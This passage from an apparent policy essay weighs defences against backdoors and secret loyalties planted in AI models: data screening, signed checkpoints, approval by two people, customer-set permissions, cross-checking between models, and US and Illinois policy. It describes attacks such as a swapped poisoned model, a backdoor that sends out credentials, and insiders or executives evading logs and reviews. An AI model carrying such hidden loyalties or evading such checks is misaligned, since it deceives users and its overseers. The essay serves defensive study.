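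A stricter filter also discards more good text. If it wrongly rejected 1% of 100 trillion tokens, the developer would lose a trillion tokens. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects inductive backdoors or subliminal learning in training data. They suggest adding known bad examples to the data to see whether the filter catches them. This test could also show that an employee had secretly weakened the filter.

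### Fingerprints of the weights

A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A developer can publish a model's hash and sign it with a private key, so anyone who downloads the model can confirm it is the official release. PoisonGPT would have failed this test. The test doesn't help users who want a compressed or fine-tuned copy, because honest changes alter the hash too. For those copies, each person who changed the model would have to sign a statement naming the model they started from and the changes they made.

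Banerjee and Aarne worry that someone inside a company could train a poisoned model separately and swap it for the real one. They recommend signing saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, at each stage of development and regularly comparing the model in service with the approved version.

Checking is harder during training because the weights keep changing. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so saving it after each of 100,000 training steps would take 200,000 terabytes. An auditor could instead repeat part of the training and compare the results, but developers can't yet repeat a large training run exactly.

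A signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. If the company's leaders planted the function, the signature on the official release will be genuine.

### Approval by two people

Banerjee and Aarne want several people to approve a model before it is deployed, and someone to verify independently that the deployed version is the approved one. xAI's experience in 2025 shows the need, since the company said two changes to Grok's instructions had gone ahead without proper approval.

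If one employee in 1,000 were willing to plant a hidden function, the chance that two employees picked at random were both willing would be about one in a million. But approvers aren't paired at random. A manager may choose the second one, or a foreign intelligence service may recruit both. A busy colleague may also approve a change without reading it.

Executives are the hardest to stop this way. Banerjee and Aarne note that executives can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. A rule constrains them only if someone they can't dismiss enforces it. For example, a company could send its logs to an outside auditor as it creates them. An executive couldn't then delete an entry, but could still try to keep the tampering from being logged.

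### Limits on deployed agents

Customers do not need the developer's help to limit what an agent can do. An agent that summarises meetings does not need to read passwords. One that writes code can work in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and connect only to approved internet addresses. That connection limit would have stopped the SilentCall backdoor from sending out the stolen credentials.

These limits work no matter who planted the function, even the developer's chief executive. They are much less useful when the payload is part of the agent's normal output, such as slanted advice or a subtle flaw in a program. Banerjee and Aarne therefore also recommend monitoring outputs and the model's written reasoning.

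| Check | Outsider who poisons data | Employee acting alone | Developer's leadership | Stranger who alters a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened and logged data | Needs more poison | Leaves a record | Can control the records | Unaffected |
| Signed checkpoints | Unaffected | Can't easily swap a file | Can sign a tampered model | Can't pass the copy off as official |
| Approval by two people | Unaffected | Needs an accomplice or a careless colleague | Can override it | Unaffected |
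| Logs of instructions to internal AI systems | Unaffected | Has to avoid the company's AI | Can escape if it controls the logs | Unaffected |
| Outside audits | May get caught | May get caught | May get caught if auditors choose what to inspect | Unaffected |
| Narrow permissions set by the customer | Can do less harm | Can do less harm | Can do less harm | Can do less harm |

### Are secret loyalties easier to stop than accidents?

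In May 2026 Banerjee argued that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, in which a model acquires harmful aims that nobody intended. One of his five reasons, that different companies' models are unlikely to share a loyalty, needs a longer discussion.

The method of planting a loyalty in a model might also provide a way to detect it. Defenders with as much skill and computing power as the attacker can plant similar loyalties in test models, study the traces and look for them in other models. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, and undetectable cryptographic backdoors are an exception. Researchers can also build test models with the kinds of aims that might arise by accident, so this advantage isn't unique to planted loyalties.

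Banerjee's next reason is that a company can monitor what its staff tell its AI systems to do. He expects attackers to use automated AI researchers, because planting a sophisticated loyalty would probably be too hard for one person. They would have to give the AI fairly plain instructions, which would remain readable even if the AI's work became too complex for people to follow. If 2,000 employees each send 100 instructions a day and a monitor flags one in 10,000, investigators would have a manageable 20 to examine each day.

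But an attacker doesn't need an automated researcher to create a narrow loyalty like the one in Lamerton and Roger's work. The attacker could also use an open-weight model on a private computer, or claim to be making a model organism for safety research. An outsider who poisons web pages gives the company's AI no instructions.

Banerjee also argues that defenders need to catch each attacker only once. An employee caught planting a hidden loyalty can lose the job, face prosecution and never work at a leading developer again. Accidental misalignment has no culprit to remove, so it may return in the next training run. This advantage depends on identifying the attacker, and nobody has identified the person behind the XZ Utils backdoor. Banerjee accepts that states are harder to shut out, and a state that loses one agent can recruit another. The person a model is loyal to may not be the culprit,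 since an admirer could make a model loyal to a politician without the politician's knowledge.

The remaining reason is that few principals are plausible. Banerjee counts about 25 who deserve high priority, mainly senior officials and the leaders of AI companies, and 500 to 2,000 more if the list includes everyone with access to training. Testers could try every name on either list, but Lamerton and Roger's audits suggest that knowing the right name often isn't enough.

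Banerjee calls loyalties "strictly" easier to defend against than accidents. That goes too far, because an attacker can test several versions of a loyalty against the known defences and use the one that passes, while accidents aren't designed to evade a scanner. He adds that defending against loyalties isn't necessarily easy, and he isn't confident that companies have the monitoring they need.

### Checking one company's model with another's

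If Anthropic's model were secretly loyal to someone, OpenAI's model would probably not be loyal to the same person, because the attacker would have had to tamper with both. Banerjee suggests that a government could give the same problem to Claude, Gemini and GPT and have them check one another's work. But accidental misalignment might have the same cause at every company, so three misaligned models could all miss the same flaw.

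Cross-checking a model's output with other models doesn't require anyone to guess the trigger, because the reviewing models examine the payload when it appears. Suppose two models review code for planted flaws, and each detects 60% of them. If their misses are independent, 16% of the flaws get past both, but this rises to 40% if they miss the same ones. With political advice, a comparison may show only that the models' answers differ, without revealing which model has the hidden slant.

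Models from different companies may be less independent than they appear. Developers train on much of the same web text, so an outsider who poisons web pages could plant the same backdoor in several models. Developers may also buy data from the same contractor or start from the same open-weight model. Suppose each of two models has a 2% chance of containing a particular hidden function. The chance that both contain it is 0.04% if the risks are independent, but about 1%, or 25 times as high, if half of each model's risk comes from a shared source.

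Distillation may be another link between models. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that American security agencies named six Chinese companies in September over industrial-scale distillation of American models. Moonshot was one of them, but it denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's gains, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). If Kimi was distilled from Claude, it might share some of Claude's faults, although CTGT's experiment shows that a student model doesn't always inherit its teacher's slant. A buyer who wants independent reviewers therefore needs to know what each was trained on, which few developers disclose.

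Cross-checking also needs rivals that can understand each other's work. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead as AI speeds up AI research. A weaker model could still detect an agent contacting a strange server, but might miss a flaw that a much stronger model had disguised. The leading company could use its own older models as reviewers, but they might have the same hidden loyalty.

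### Do audit laws ask about hidden functions?

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require annual outside audits of the largest AI developers. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), the main duties in the law, SB 315, apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 2028 these companies must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by insiders or outsiders.

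Auditors will test whether a company complies with its own framework, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). The state's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive the full reports, and the public will see redacted summaries. An auditor could use the rule on weights to examine signatures, access logs and approvals. But neither law firm's summary mentions a duty to search the model for backdoors or secret loyalties. A company's leaders could also argue that a change they ordered was authorised.

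The incident-reporting rules are also better suited to catching a disloyal employee than a disloyal company. Hunton's examples of reportable incidents include a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that makes catastrophic harm more likely. A model that deceives customers on the developer's behalf would be reportable only if it met another criterion, such as causing a catastrophe.

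Two other parts of the law may do more to restrain executives. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for whistleblowers and may not retaliate against them, and from 2027 the law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* puts the maximum fine at $3 million per violation, which adds almost nothing to what a large company would already lose if someone exposed the violation.

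TechNet, an industry group, objected that the Illinois law would have private auditors make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's sponsor in the Illinois House replied that specialist and accounting firms could do the work. Such firms can check a company's procedures, but nobody has a test that could certify that a leading model has no hidden functions. California and New York have similar laws without the outside audits (Mondaq, *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). The size thresholds also exclude anyone who spends $100 altering a downloaded model.

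### Proposals for the US government

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that intelligence agencies try to break into AI developers' systems, while private security firms try to poison models on isolated test equipment. They cite as a precedent Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team used publicly available tools to expose weaknesses in American military networks. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and by the third year the government could make the exercises compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. The two aren't sure whether isolated equipment would be realistic enough, or how to test the poisoning of pretraining data, where the poisoning has to survive all the later training.

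They also want NIST to write voluntary security standards with three levels. The lowest would protect against about ten skilled people with up to $1 million, and the highest against a state that assigns 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion to an operation.

Another proposal is a centre where developers, data-centre operators and security agencies would share information about attacks, with protection from antitrust claims. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a similar centre, but for industries that use AI. The last proposal is for government research agencies to fund three programmes, on detecting tampered models, securing training equipment and controlling models that nobody can fully trust.

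These measures would help a company that wants to keep attackers out. They would do less against company leaders who planted a function themselves, because the standards are voluntary and the company would decide what to share. The exercises would also show American intelligence agencies each developer's weaknesses, which is a drawback for anyone who regards those agencies as possible attackers.

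The Action Plan's request that CAISI check adversaries' models for backdoors had led to no published search by the summer of 2026.

### Whether to ban, test or restrict Chinese models

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, reports that American officials might stop companies from using Chinese open-weight models started a public dispute. The government could ban these models without finding a backdoor. According to Just Security, the US prohibited Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024, regardless of how well it worked, because Russian law compelled the company to cooperate with the intelligence services. China has a similar law, and no inspection can yet show that a large language model is free of backdoors, so a cautious government could reason the same way.

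Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed the concerns and said that people should use excellent open models. Some people had accused Anthropic of seeking a ban to protect its business, but Anthropic (2026) said that it had never advocated one. It argued that banning use by American companies wouldn't stop hostile governments or criminals. That is a good argument about weapons and hacking, but it is weaker for hidden functions, because their victims would include the businesses that a ban covered. Anthropic preferred to limit China's access to chips, act against distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

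The Just Security article proposes publishing test results first, then setting standards, and then restricting models on that basis. It argues that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to allies and businesses, and that no ban can recall weights people have already downloaded. It estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular testing by CAISI. But it is too optimistic in listing backdoors among the things testers can measure.

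In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) criticises the government's voluntary safety reviews for apparently leaving out open-weight models. He wants to make reviews compulsory and ban the models that fail. He argues that the government could enforce the ban by acting against large cloud companies and repositories such as Hugging Face, though he concedes that it can't easily reach offshore services. A review of an official release would not cover altered copies, but a repository could at least compare their hashes with those of the approved version.

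In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published an order, signed that summer, to remove the developer DeepSeek's products from civilian agencies' computer systems. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology (IBTimes UK, *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems*, 2026). Private businesses may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

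The department's main concern was that users' data could reach the Chinese government. It added that the models might contain malware, but IBTimes UK reports that the research the department cited had found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Most of this reasoning applies to DeepSeek's own service, not to its open-weight models running on American servers. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that the order names no other Chinese developer. Booz Allen had found a much larger change in the code of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder than in DeepSeek's.

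The order may do more to reveal where models come from than to detect hidden functions in them. The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) says that many federal contractors must now make reasonable inquiries into whether they or their subcontractors used anything built on DeepSeek, and report any use within three business days of finding it. They will have to ask suppliers which base model a product uses, which some might otherwise never have done.

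China may restrict its models too. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that on 16 October China proposed export controls whose thresholds include 10²⁶ training calculations, two trillion weights and a place among the world's top ten models. Access through websites and apps would remain exempt. If China adopted the draft and refused to license the release of weights, foreigners could still use its best new models but could not carry out white-box audits of them.

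Another American rule, which took effect on 19 November, limits the advanced computing power that Chinese companies can use in overseas data centres. VOA reported on 3 December that the rule could delay the next flagship models from Moonshot and Zhipu, the developer of GLM. It may slow China's progress, but it won't help anyone find a hidden function in models that people have already downloaded.
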